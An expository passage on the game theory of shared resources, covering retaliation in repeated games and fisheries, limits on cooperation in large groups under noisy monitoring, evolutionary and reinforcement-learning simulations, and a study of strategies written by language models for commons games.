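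The violator loses one round's payoff of 13.23, so the suspension deters cheating at discount factors of 7.44/13.23 = 0.56 and above. A suspended user who harvests anyway can earn 3.31 but must then sit out the next round too, and that loss outweighs the gain at any discount factor above 0.25. Suspension therefore deters cheating at lower discount factors than permanent retaliation does, and the punishers gain nothing by calling it off.

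Suspension works less well in larger groups. If a group of ten suspends one user, the other nine earn 2.1 each by harvesting as they please, compared with 5.3 under restraint, so everybody would prefer to forgive. Suspension also requires users to know who cheated, which is difficult when they cannot observe harvests accurately.

### What changes when the stock can fall

A violation does no lasting damage to the token pool, which is full again by the next round, whereas in a fishery it leaves a smaller stock to share. This makes cheating less attractive, since the violator also has to harvest from the smaller stock. But it can leave the others little to harvest in retaliation, and their retaliation depletes the stock further.

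*A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to games in which players' choices change the conditions they face later, as harvests change a fish stock. The result assumes that no single player can make a change irreversible, as *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) explains. Whatever one user does, the others must have a way to act that can bring the stock back to any earlier level. Very patient users then care little about how long recovery takes, so today's stock has almost no effect on what they can achieve in the long run.

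This condition fails when one user can wipe out the resource. In the pond example, a user who races empties the pond, so the other has no way to retaliate. Remembering past catches therefore doesn't help, and restraint still requires a discount factor of at least 0.89.

The danger of destroying the resource can be enough by itself to keep users in an agreement. Walker, Weikard and Richter (2015), in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Fish Pact*, extend the fish war of the previous section by adding a risk of collapse that depends on harvests. They find that an agreement among all users, however many there are, can be stable if free-riding would exhaust the stock. An agreement lacks this protection if cheating would only reduce the stock.

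Dutta's theorem also assumes that users are so patient that a slow recovery hardly matters to them. But people who share a forest may meet every week while the trees take decades to grow back. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, model this by making the periods shorter while keeping the resource's speed of change and the users' impatience the same per year. The payoffs that users can sustain then depend on the starting state, so a group that inherits a ruined forest may be able to sustain a smaller range of payoffs than a group that inherits a healthy one.

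A known final round can weaken the threat of retaliation here as well. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, shows that the folk theorem can still hold over a long but finite horizon under an additional assumption. Roughly, the game must have an equilibrium whose payoffs don't depend on the current state and, for each player, another equilibrium that is worse for that player, so that players can still threaten punishment near the end.

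### Retaliation in the fish war

Cowens and Lewis (1982), in *The Great Fish War: A Cooperative Solution*, used the theory of repeated games to ask when a credible threat of retaliation would enforce cooperation in Levhari and Mirman's fishery. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, studied agreements in the same fishery that are sustained by the threat that, if the agreement collapses, users will go back to the equilibrium in which they respond only to the stock.

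The critical discount factor for this threat follows from the harvest shares in the previous section. Take two users with a = 0.5 and a discount factor of b = 0.95. Under the planner's rule, they leave 47.5% of the stock and catch 26% each. If one keeps to the rule, 74% of the stock is left for the other. A user who breaks the rule does best to treat this 74% as a sole owner would, leaving 47.5% of it and catching the rest, which is 39% of the whole stock.

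The violator's catch rises by 47.5%, which adds log 1.475 = 0.389 to this year's payoff. But only 35% of the stock remains instead of 47.5%, which reduces the violator's payoff from later years by 0.276. The net gain is 0.113, so the damage to the stock cancels about 70% of the benefit even without retaliation.

Retaliation then lowers the violator's payoff by the equivalent of 0.111 in every later year, which is the 12% rise in catches from the previous section's table, expressed as a logarithm. At a discount factor of 0.95, those losses have a present value of 19 × 0.111 = 2.10, so they far exceed the gain from cheating.

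With n users, write k for ab, the share that the planner leaves. The same steps give

net gain = log(1 + (n − 1)k) + k/(1 − k) × log((1 + (n − 1)k)/n)

yearly loss = log((n − (n − 1)k)/n) + k/(1 − k) × log(n − (n − 1)k).

The first term of the gain is the larger catch, and the second is the damage to the stock. The first term of the loss is the smaller catch that users get at a given stock when they restrain themselves, and the second is the larger stock that restraint preserves. Users hold back if the net gain is at most b/(1 − b) times the yearly loss.

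Because k depends on b, one has to find the critical value numerically. For two users it is 0.551, where the net gain is 0.072 and the yearly loss is 0.059. For five users it is 0.596, where the net gain is 0.435 and the yearly loss is 0.295. The table compares these values with those for the token pool (ignoring its ceiling of 30 tokens per user).

| Users | Critical discount factor, token pool | Critical discount factor, fish war |
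|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

In the fish war, adding users makes restraint only slightly harder to sustain. As their number grows, the critical value approaches 1/(1 + a), which is two-thirds here. The logarithmic payoff is a large part of the reason. One violator among a hundred users can catch about 33 times the usual amount, but this raises the violator's payoff by only 3.5. Retaliation by a hundred users leaves almost no fish, which is a very heavy loss on a logarithmic scale. The token pool's payoff is not logarithmic, so a violator's extra gain counts in full.

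Memory thus allows much more restraint in the model. With a discount factor of 0.95, ten users who respond only to the stock leave 8% of the fish each year, while ten equally patient users who are able to retaliate can leave 47.5%. Cave finds that threats can make all users better off, but that repeated or severe violations limit how far users can still cooperate. He also analyses which agreements would survive if users could renegotiate them.

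### A slower fishery with unequal users

The fish war's favorable results also depend on rapid regrowth. *Fishing as a Supergame* (Hannesson, 1997) applied trigger strategies to a fishery where the stock grows logistically and fish become more expensive to catch as they become scarcer. Each user's payoff is the money earned rather than its logarithm. After a violation, everyone fishes the stock down each year until another fish would cost more to catch than it sells for.

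In one of his cases, the stock grows by at most 20% a year, and catching a fish from an unfished stock costs a tenth of its price. With a discount factor of 0.9, at most two users can sustain the optimum. The limit rises to three users at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99.

At 0.95, so few users can sustain restraint because a violator keeps the whole windfall while everyone shares the later losses. The windfall is large because a slow-growing stock contains many years' worth of profit. In units where the whole unfished stock would sell for 100, users following the optimal plan leave a stock of about 44 and together earn 3.9 a year. A violator who fishes the rest of the stock down to 10 gains 19.4 at once, and after that the whole group earns only 0.1 a year. With three users, each one's share of the later losses is worth 23.6 today, which is enough to deter cheating. With four, it is worth 17.7, which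 is too little.

Raising the maximum growth rate from 20% to 50% roughly doubles the number of users who can cooperate. Higher fishing costs also help sustain cooperation, because they make it unprofitable to fish the stock down very far.

Retaliation can be temporary, but in a slow fishery it must last a long time. With the numbers above, Hannesson's formula requires at least 16 years of retaliation to deter one of two users, and 34 years to deter one of three. Governments seem unlikely to keep ruining a shared fishery for 34 years as punishment. *Cooperation in the commons* (2006) instead looks for the worst punishment that users would still be willing to carry out, because such a threat sustains restraint under the widest range of conditions. Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2008) propose harsh punishment followed by forgiveness, and consider this consistent with how people behave in experiments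 and in real commons.

These calculations assume identical users. Hannesson finds that even a small cost advantage for one user can sharply reduce the number who can cooperate, often to little more than two. The lower-cost fleet can still fish profitably when the stock is too thin for the others, so it loses less if cooperation breaks down. He is more optimistic about cooperation when each country fishes in its own waters and the fish spread out again between seasons, because a country that overfishes can then deplete only part of the stock before the others respond.

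Restraint can also fail when players are unequally patient. *International fisheries agreements* (2024) models two countries that have different discount factors and divide their joint catch by a fixed rule. Their agreement eventually breaks down, whatever the rule. The countries can prevent this by adjusting the division over time so that neither gains by leaving.

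## Theory: many users and hidden harvests

The threats in the previous section mostly depend on everyone seeing what everyone else took. But fishermen who land their catch at different harbours may know only how much fish is left.

In the token pool, this makes little difference as long as the users know the exact total. If four users have agreed to take 11.5 tokens each and the total is 47 instead of 46, somebody has cheated. Permanent retaliation and the one-round punishment work as before, because neither requires the users to know who cheated. The users lose only the punishments that single out the violator, such as suspension.

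### A punishment for the whole group

Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, design a group punishment for a fishery with three or more users. All users see the stock at the start and end of each year, so they know the total catch but not who caught what. Regrowth is predictable, and fishing costs rise as the stock falls, as in Hannesson's fishery.

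Each user starts by taking an equal share of the planner's harvest. If the stock is smaller than planned at the end of a year, everyone overfishes the next year and pushes it so low that they all lose money. If the stock ends the punishment year exactly at the intended level, the users let it recover and go back to sharing the planner's harvest. If not, the punishment starts again.

Each user's loss in the punishment year exactly cancels the value of everything that follows. If the recovering fishery is worth 100 to each user, each must lose 100 in the year of overfishing. A violator's payoffs from the start of the punishment therefore add up to zero. No equilibrium can give a user less than that, because anyone can stay in port forever and earn zero.

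The strategy is an equilibrium if two main conditions hold:

- Starting from an unfished sea, restraint must be worth at least as much to a user as the most that user could grab in one year. If this holds for an unfished sea, it also holds at every lower stock.
- In a punishment year, the other users' overfishing must be enough by itself to wipe out the year's profit. Otherwise a user could make money by refusing to join in and fishing only a little.

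Adding users makes restraint less attractive, because each user gets a smaller share of the planner's harvest. But it also makes refusing to punish less attractive, because the others do more of the overfishing (two-thirds in a group of three, three-quarters in a group of four). In a numerical example with logistic growth and a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment condition holds for four users but not for three. With four or more users, the restraint condition is stricter than the punishment condition, and each additional user makes it harder to meet.

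This does not prove that four users cooperate more easily than three. Where the punishment condition fails, users could still threaten a milder punishment, which might be enough to sustain cooperation. Tarui and colleagues say only that their example suggests the effect.

### When bad luck looks like cheating

In that model, the stock is low only if somebody cheated, but in a real fishery a hard winter can also reduce it. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand.

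The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce their single-round equilibrium amounts for a fixed number of periods, and then restrict output again. Users of a fishery could agree on a trigger stock in the same way.

A firm that produces slightly more than agreed earns more now but makes a price war slightly more likely. In equilibrium, these two effects exactly balance at the agreed output, so no firm cheats. Every price war therefore follows weak demand, and every firm knows this. The firms still raise output, because that is each one's best reply when the others raise theirs. If they agreed to ignore low prices, each would gain by cheating in normal times.

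Players now lose some of the gains from cooperation even when nobody cheats. In Green and Porter's example with weekly prices, each normal week has a 2.5% chance of setting off a ten-week price war, so the firms have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in one. These figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. In this model, price wars keep firms from cheating, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that a cartel was falling apart.

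The laboratory experiment in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* supports part of this theory. Monitoring was key to helping players collude, but their behaviour fit permanent price wars better than temporary ones.

### One user in a noisy total

The threat weakens as the group grows, because one user's cheating becomes harder to tell from chance. Suppose each user's harvest varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 unit, independently of the others'. The users see only the total, and they punish everyone when it exceeds a threshold that honest play exceeds 5% of the time.

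With four users, the total has a standard deviation of 2, and the line is 3.3 units above the expected total. A user who takes one unit too much raises the chance of punishment from 5% to 12.6%. With a hundred users, the standard deviation is 10 and the line is 16.4 units above the expected total, so the same extra unit raises the chance to only 6.1%.

| Users | Chance of punishment if one user takes a unit too much | Loss needed to deter it, as a multiple of the gain | Average cost per round to an honest user, as a multiple of the gain |
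|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.6% | 13 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 6.1% | 89 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 960 | 48 |

The loss in the third column is the gain divided by the increase in the chance of punishment. The last column is 5% of that loss, since honest users trigger the punishment 5% of the time. Cooperation is worthwhile only if it benefits each user by more than the amount in the last column.

In the token pool, this can work with four users. At a discount factor of 0.95, going back to 18.4 tokens for five rounds after each crossing is just enough to keep them at 11.5. Three rounds would deter users from taking a whole token too much, but they would still gain by taking a fraction of a token too much. They spend a fifth of all rounds in punishment, and their average payoff is about 7% lower than if they could see one another's harvests.

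Rarer, harsher punishments waste less. If honest play triggers the punishment only 1% of the time, four users need a loss of 42 times the gain, but the average loss to an honest user falls from 0.66 to 0.42 times the gain. The economist David Pearce, quoted in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), explains that, in general, a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of outcomes, so it separates good behaviour from bad less accurately. The best scheme therefore switches only between the best and the worst available equilibrium.

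However, harsher punishment cannot deter cheating in a large group. With four users and the 5% line, cheating makes punishment 2.5 times as likely. To get the same ratio with a hundred users, the line would have to be about nine standard deviations above the expected total. If everyone were honest, the total would cross that line about once in 50 billion billion rounds. Cheating would still almost never lead to punishment, so the punishment would have to be enormous to deter anyone.

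Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. If punishments and rewards always move all users' payoffs together, cooperation can survive as the group grows only if 1/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor, grows roughly exponentially with the number of users. This is true even if everybody can see each user's catch exactly, because the catches still vary by chance.

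### Formal limits on large groups

The previous section showed that large groups need more patience even when everyone sees every harvest. Several lines of research find further obstacles.

In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson asked how reciprocity could evolve in groups of more than two. They considered individuals who cooperate as long as enough of the others did so last time. If these reciprocators require everyone else to have cooperated, they can almost never sustain cooperation while they are rare. When they make up 10% of the population, a random partner has a one-in-ten chance of being a reciprocator, but the chance that all nine partners in a random group of ten are reciprocators is one in a billion. A more tolerant rule lets free riders profit from the others' restraint. Boyd and Richerson concluded that the conditions for reciprocity to evolve become very restrictive as groups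 grow. In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis and colleagues still wrote that, in existing models, cooperation among nonrelatives is stable only in small groups.

*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player facing many small ones. Its result would apply to a regulator who can only open or close the fishing season and who sees each boat's catch with some error. As the number of boats grows, the equilibria approach those of a game in which no single boat matters. This happens even though the regulator observes each boat separately, because one boat's record rarely changes a decision that affects the whole fleet.

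*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) uses a condition from data protection called differential privacy. A published statistic satisfies it if changing one person's data hardly changes the probability of any result. When the players' signals meet a strict enough version of this condition, players with a given discount factor stay close to a single-round equilibrium in every period. Adding noise to a published total to protect fishermen's privacy would therefore also make overfishing harder to punish.

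Sugaya and Wolitzky's main result combines group size, patience and monitoring in one expression,

(1 − d)N/C,

where N is the number of users and C is the most information that the shared signal can carry about what individual users did. A signal with only two possible values, such as "above the line" and "below the line", carries at most one bit. If the expression is large, users in every equilibrium behave, on average, almost as they would in a single round. A total stock or a total catch usually carries a limited amount of information however many people fish, so the required patience rises in proportion to N. If the group grows from 100 to 10,000 users and the signal stays the same, the discount factor has to rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 to keep the expression constant.

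The result depends on noise. If nobody makes mistakes, a single alarm that goes off whenever anybody overharvests can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each user knows that a violation would set it off. But if each of 1,000 users overharvests by accident 1% of the time, the alarm stays silent in only about one round in 23,000, so another violation has almost no effect on whether it goes off.

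The result also concerns the average user, so it does not rule out restraint by a few important users. If one trawler does most of the damage in a bay full of rowing boats, monitoring the trawler may be enough.

### Strangers who keep changing partners

In some communities, people deal in pairs and rarely meet the same partner twice. A victim of cheating can't retaliate against the cheat, and the cheat's next partner doesn't know what happened. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that such strangers can still sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma through contagion. Each person cooperates until a partner cheats them, then cheats every later partner.

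A single violation then spreads through the community. In a population of 100 that forms new random pairs each round, about 2 people are cheating after one round, 4 after two, 28 after five and 93 after eight. The first cheater soon meets mostly people who cheat back. Doubling the population delays the spread by only about one round, so patient people still have a reason not to cheat first.

Contagion has two weaknesses. A player who is cheated for the first time may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the breakdown, so Kandori needed a condition on the payoffs to make defecting in turn worthwhile. A single mistake can also destroy cooperation throughout the community. Ellison dealt with both problems by making the punishment less severe. In one version, players start cooperating again after a random event that everyone can see.

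Sugaya and Wolitzky's expression explains why a large population is less of an obstacle here than in a fishery with one published total. Each person observes their own partner, so the total information grows with the population. But that information is scattered and takes time to spread. Contagion also sustains cooperation only if everyone is willing to cooperate at the start, because one person who always cheats sets it off in the first round.

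### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

Users, or a researcher studying them, may also be unable to work out an equilibrium, even though the folk theorem shows that a repeated game has many. With only two players, the theorem does make finding one easy. In 2005, Michael Littman and Peter Stone published a fast method that computes the worst payoff each player can force on the other and uses it as a threat.

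Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that this is no longer easy with three players. They showed how to turn any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, when repeated, correspond to those of the original game played once. Finding an equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is therefore at least as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once, and no known method is fast for all two-player games. The threats are also hard to compute. Finding the lowest payoff that two players can force on a third belongs to a class of problems with no known fast solution, as *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes.

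Borgs and colleagues conclude from this result that, in general games with three or more players, no fast method of learning during play can always be a best reply to opponents who use the same method.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute what it implies. They argue that if fast computation matters because real players have limited computing power, then potential cheats have limited computing power too. Their players also remember earlier calculations and can use encryption. After a violation, the punishers exchange a secret key through their moves in the game, then coordinate a punishment that the violator cannot predict. With these changes, there is a fast method for finding an approximate equilibrium.

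The hardness result is about the worst case among all possible games. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) points out that the problem is often quick to solve in practice. In the token pool, a few lines of algebra gave the equilibrium of 18.4 tokens, and repeating it every round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Hardness is therefore mostly not a concern for commons with identical users and simple payoffs, but it becomes more serious when users differ and their payoffs follow no simple pattern.

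### Information that restores cooperation

More accurate measurement helps if the noise comes from measurement error, but not if it comes from luck in the catches. In the example above, a hundred users would be in the same position as four if better measurement cut the standard deviation of each user's harvest from 1 to 0.2.

Publishing separate totals for smaller groups also helps. If the hundred users fish in 25 separate bays, each with its own published total and punishment, a violation again raises the chance of punishment to 12.6%. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit still applies if the undivided total is shown to a trusted manager who advises each user privately, because the limit depends on how informative the signal is, not on who sees it.

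Inspecting a few users at random can work even when watching everyone would cost too much. Suppose inspectors check five of the hundred users each round and penalise anyone whose catch exceeds a threshold that an honest user exceeds 5% of the time. An honest user then has a 0.25% chance of a penalty in any round, and a user who takes one unit too much has a 1.3% chance. Deterrence requires a penalty of about 95 times the gain from the extra unit, similar to the 89 times under group punishment. But an honest user's average penalty is only 0.24 times the gain, compared with 4.5 times under group punishment, because a high catch leads to a penalty for one person instead of a hundred.

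Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that random inspection is close to the best possible use of limited information. It can sustain cooperation when patience or information exceeds what their limit requires by only a factor of log N. They also describe a cartel that checks individuals, the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which monitors the sales of its more than 7,000 members. The federation can search violators' premises and impound their syrup, and violators can eventually lose their farms. Members don't seem to comply out of fear of a general price war.

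Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, consider large populations in which some people never contribute to a public good, whatever happens. Voluntary contributions then collapse if the group can only offer rewards, even if it has complete information about individuals and can reward each contributor separately. Contributions can survive if the group can penalize those who don't contribute.

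## Simulations: populations that learn or imitate

Game theory can show that a harvest plan is an equilibrium, but few fishermen calculate equilibria. They are more likely to copy neighbours who do well, or to try things and keep what works. Researchers simulate such populations to see whether they reach an equilibrium and, if so, which of the many possible ones.

### Copying whoever earns more

Copying the highest earner can lead users away from an equilibrium. Suppose the four users of the token pool each take 18.4 tokens, and one of them tries taking 20. The reward per token falls from 0.46 to 0.42, and that user's payoff falls from 8.46 to 8.40. But the other three earn only 7.73. If they copy whoever earned the most, they will take 20 as well. As long as tokens are worth anything, the user who takes the most also earns the most, so the increases can continue until everyone takes 23 tokens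 and nobody earns anything. The users then waste the whole surplus, as Gordon's open-access fleet does.

The equilibrium survives, however, if there are many pools and users compare themselves with people in other pools. A user who takes 20 tokens still earns 8.40, but people there earn 8.46, so they have no reason to copy that user.

Evolutionary game theorists often describe copying in a very large population with the replicator equation. If z is the share of users who hold back, then

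rate of change of z = z(1 − z) × (average payoff of those who hold back − average payoff of the rest).

The more successful strategy spreads. It spreads slowly while one strategy is rare, because users then seldom meet anyone who does things differently.

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues illustrate the equation with a prisoner's dilemma in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (2016). Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When a share z of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 3z on average and defectors earn 5z + (1 − z), which is 1 + z more. Unless everyone cooperates at the start, the share of cooperators shrinks towards zero.

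The payoffs in this example never change. In a fishery, however, heavy fishing pays well while fish are plentiful and poorly once they are scarce, so the strategy can become less profitable as it spreads.

### When harvests change the payoffs

Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020), in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*, combine the replicator equation with Schaefer's logistic growth. Users fish either lightly or heavily. If everyone fished lightly, the fleet would catch a share l of the stock each year, and if everyone fished heavily it would catch a larger share h. With z as the share of users who fish lightly, the stock S changes by

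rate of change of S = rS(1 − S/K) − [lz + h(1 − z)]S.

In the bay with K = 1,000 tonnes and r = 0.4, suppose l is 10% and h is 30% (values for illustration only). The stock settles at 750 tonnes if everyone fishes lightly and at 250 if everyone fishes heavily. Both fleets catch 75 tonnes a year, but the heavy-fishing fleet puts in three times the effort.

Suppose a day's fishing pays for itself only when the stock is above 400 tonnes. Heavy fishing earns more than light fishing above that level and loses more below it. Users switch to heavy fishing when the stock is above 400 tonnes and back to light fishing when it is below, until the stock settles at 400 tonnes with 30% of users fishing lightly. The fleet then makes no profit, whereas if everyone fished lightly, the yearly profit would be worth 35 tonnes of fish. An observer who saw only the stock and the catch might still think the fishery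 was well managed, because the fleet lands 96 tonnes a year, close to the maximum sustainable yield of 100.

If better boats push the break-even stock below 250 tonnes, heavy fishing always earns more. Everyone takes it up, and the stock stays at 250. (The model assumes that h is smaller than r, so the stock never disappears altogether.)

Tilman and colleagues show that the boom-and-bust swings in such a fishery die out. The stock may overshoot at first, but it settles because the advantage of heavy fishing depends only on the stock and not on how many others fish heavily. The swings can last only if fishers also have a reason to do what most others are doing.

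To make this precise, they describe any game with two strategies and payoffs that change in a straight line by four incentives:

| | Stock is rich: gain from switching to heavy fishing | Stock is poor: gain from switching to light fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has switched | lead a gold rush | lead an environmental movement |
| Everybody else has switched | follow a gold rush | follow an environmental movement |

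A population that fishes heavily on a poor stock will keep doing so if nobody gains by being the first to cut back. A population that fishes lightly on a rich stock will also stay as it is if nobody gains by being the first to fish heavily. When both conditions hold, the starting point determines which of these two states the population ends up in.

When both leading incentives are positive, neither extreme lasts, and the population either settles on a mix of strategies or cycles. Cycles require that both following incentives be positive, that their product exceed the product of the leading incentives, and that the resource respond slowly compared with the users. In one of Tilman and colleagues' examples, with a pollutant instead of a fish stock, the incentives to lead and follow a gold rush are 2 and 1, and those for the environmental movement are 1 and 3. The product of the following incentives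 is 3 and that of the leading incentives is 2, so cycles are possible. They occur if the pollutant closes less than about 6.5% of the gap to its resting level in the time a rare strategy with a payoff advantage of 1 takes to grow 2.7-fold.

A fishery could have such incentives to follow others if crews learn from one another, so that a technique works better as more boats use it. Tilman and colleagues find cycles in that case, but not when the price of fish falls as the total catch rises, because a lower price affects all users alike.

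Weitz and colleagues had earlier found cycles that don't depend on speed. In their model the resource has no regrowth of its own. Users who hold back repair it and the others degrade it, so its condition n, between 0 and 1, changes by

rate of change of n = n(1 − n)[θz − (1 − z)],

where θ is how much faster one user repairs than another degrades. With θ = 2, the resource improves whenever more than a third of the users hold back. Suppose that holding back pays more when the resource is poor and less when it is rich. A population that holds back restores the resource, which makes defection attractive. Defectors then take over and run the resource down until holding back pays again. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons, and they compare it with vaccination, where refusals lead to outbreaks that give people a new reason to vaccinate.

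The same comparison of products determines the outcome in their model. If the product of the following incentives is larger, the swings grow, and the population spends longer and longer near each extreme. If the product of the leading incentives is larger, the population settles on a mix of strategies and the resource settles at an intermediate level. Weitz and colleagues conclude that averting the tragedy requires a reward for those who cooperate in a depleted environment while others defect. Tilman and colleagues call this the incentive to lead an environmental movement.

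Tilman and colleagues attribute the disagreement over speed to the missing regrowth, because speed matters once the resource has its own dynamics. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) gives each location its own resource and also finds that an equilibrium replaces the cycles if the resource updates fast enough. Fish stocks regrow, so Tilman and colleagues' model is the better guide to harvesting. But the resource users in it follow fixed habits and cannot retaliate. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) covers players who adapt to their previous interactions.

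### Agents that learn by trial and error

In the models above, users choose between two given strategies. A program that uses reinforcement learning instead finds its own strategy by trying actions at random and, over many repetitions, learning to favour those that lead to more reward.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed reinforcement-learning agents on a grid where apples grow. Each agent learned separately and earned a reward only for the apples it collected itself. An apple could grow back only if other apples remained within two squares. The chance per time step was 1% with one or two apples in that range, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. A patch with no apples left stayed bare until the game restarted, which happened about every 1,000 steps. Agents could also "tag" one another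 with a beam that removed the target from the game for 25 steps.

A single agent learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

- For about 900 games the agents were clumsy, and apples stayed plentiful.
- They then became so good at harvesting that the apples ran out about halfway through each game. At the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
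- From about game 1,500 they learned to tag one another, first when apples were scarce and later when they were plentiful. The total harvest rose again to slightly above its original level.

The harvest recovered because tagged agents could not collect apples, so fewer agents were harvesting at any time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the agents often used up the apples before the game ended. The agents thus preserved the apples by learning to tag one another, without any agreement to take less.

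In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven depleted most of the map. When all the agents could tag and walls made some regions easy to defend, harvests became more unequal. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the apples for a long time.

Perolat and colleagues then treated the choice between a policy that tags and one that doesn't as a game in itself. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging however many others tagged, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag, although the group would have collected the most with seven non-taggers. The equilibrium holds only for a choice between those two learned policies, since a third might do better than either.

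Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed what the agents were trying to maximise. They used a similar apple game with five agents, in which an agent could pay 1 to fine another agent 50. Ordinary learning agents failed to sustain the apples. Hughes and colleagues then gave some agents this reward instead:

own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

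The average covers all the other agents, and rewards count for less as they age. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If only one of the four others is ahead, by 4 apples, the average lead is 1 and envy lowers the agent's reward by 5. Fining the leader lowers it by only 1 and removes the lead, so an envious agent has a reason to fine whoever takes the most.

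One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Its fines came right after the overharvesting, so the others could learn to connect the two without discovering that apples run out hundreds of steps later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared. But the fines used up a large part of what the group gained from the extra apples.

Guilt helped only slightly in this game. It worked much better in a second one, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. In groups made up entirely of agents with guilt, two of the five did most of the cleaning. Such agents are easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when enough of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues built these motives in by hand and left open whether selfish learners would evolve them.

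### Language models that write strategies

Two studies from 2025, one by Vallinder and Hughes and one by Willis and others, let strategies from language models spread by imitation in small populations that played two-player games. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, extended this approach to larger groups. They had in mind AI assistants that share a service, such as a rate-limited web interface, that slows down for everybody when some use it heavily.

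Willis and colleagues used three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into code, which played the game without further help. The researchers asked the models for either a "Collective" attitude, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", or a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". They collected 512 strategies for each model and attitude in each of three games, or 9,216 in all.

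One of the games is a commons that lasts 20 rounds. A group of n users starts with a full stock of k = 4n units. In each round, a user who holds back takes S/2n, and a user who defects takes twice as much, S/n. If S′ is what remains, the next stock is

S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to a maximum of k.

In a group of four, the full stock is 16. If everyone holds back, each takes 2 units, 8 remain, and the stock grows back to 16. If everyone defects, each takes 4, and nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

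A single defection gains the defector 2 extra units. The stock is 13.5 in the next round, then recovers to 14.6, 15.2 and so on if everyone holds back from then on. Because the stock is smaller, each of the four players, including the defector, harvests about 0.7 units less over the following rounds. In a group of 64, a defector still gains 2 units but later loses only about 0.03.

When more than a third of the group defects in every round, the stock dwindles towards zero. Users see the current stock and how many others held back in the previous round, but not who did.

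### Which strategies spread

To see which strategies would win out, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation, everyone played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

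with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. At β = 1, users copy an equally successful peer half the time and never copy anyone more than 73% of the time, so selection is fairly gentle. A user who switched received a new strategy at random from the matching set. Occasionally a model or attitude also changed by chance.

The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best. In the commons, the worst is 4 units per user, when everybody defects immediately, and the best is 42, when everybody holds back until the last round and then takes everything.

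| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |

(In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes.)

In the commons, these figures come to about 39 units per user in groups of four and 10 in groups of 64.

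The attitude labels explain only part of the difference. In groups of four, 43% of users ended up with Gemini's Collective strategies and 41% with its Selfish ones. Gemini's strategies did well in small groups whatever the mix of attitudes. When Willis and colleagues raised β to 4, Gemini's Selfish strategies rose to 87% of the population and welfare rose to 94%, although only 12% of users were still Collective. In large groups, even all-Collective Gemini strategies reached only about 50% welfare, while Collective strategies from the other two models did well at every group size.

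The effect of group size persisted when Willis and colleagues changed the settings. Welfare in the commons ranged from 83% to 94% in groups of four and from 8% to 24% in groups of 64.

### Why small groups did better

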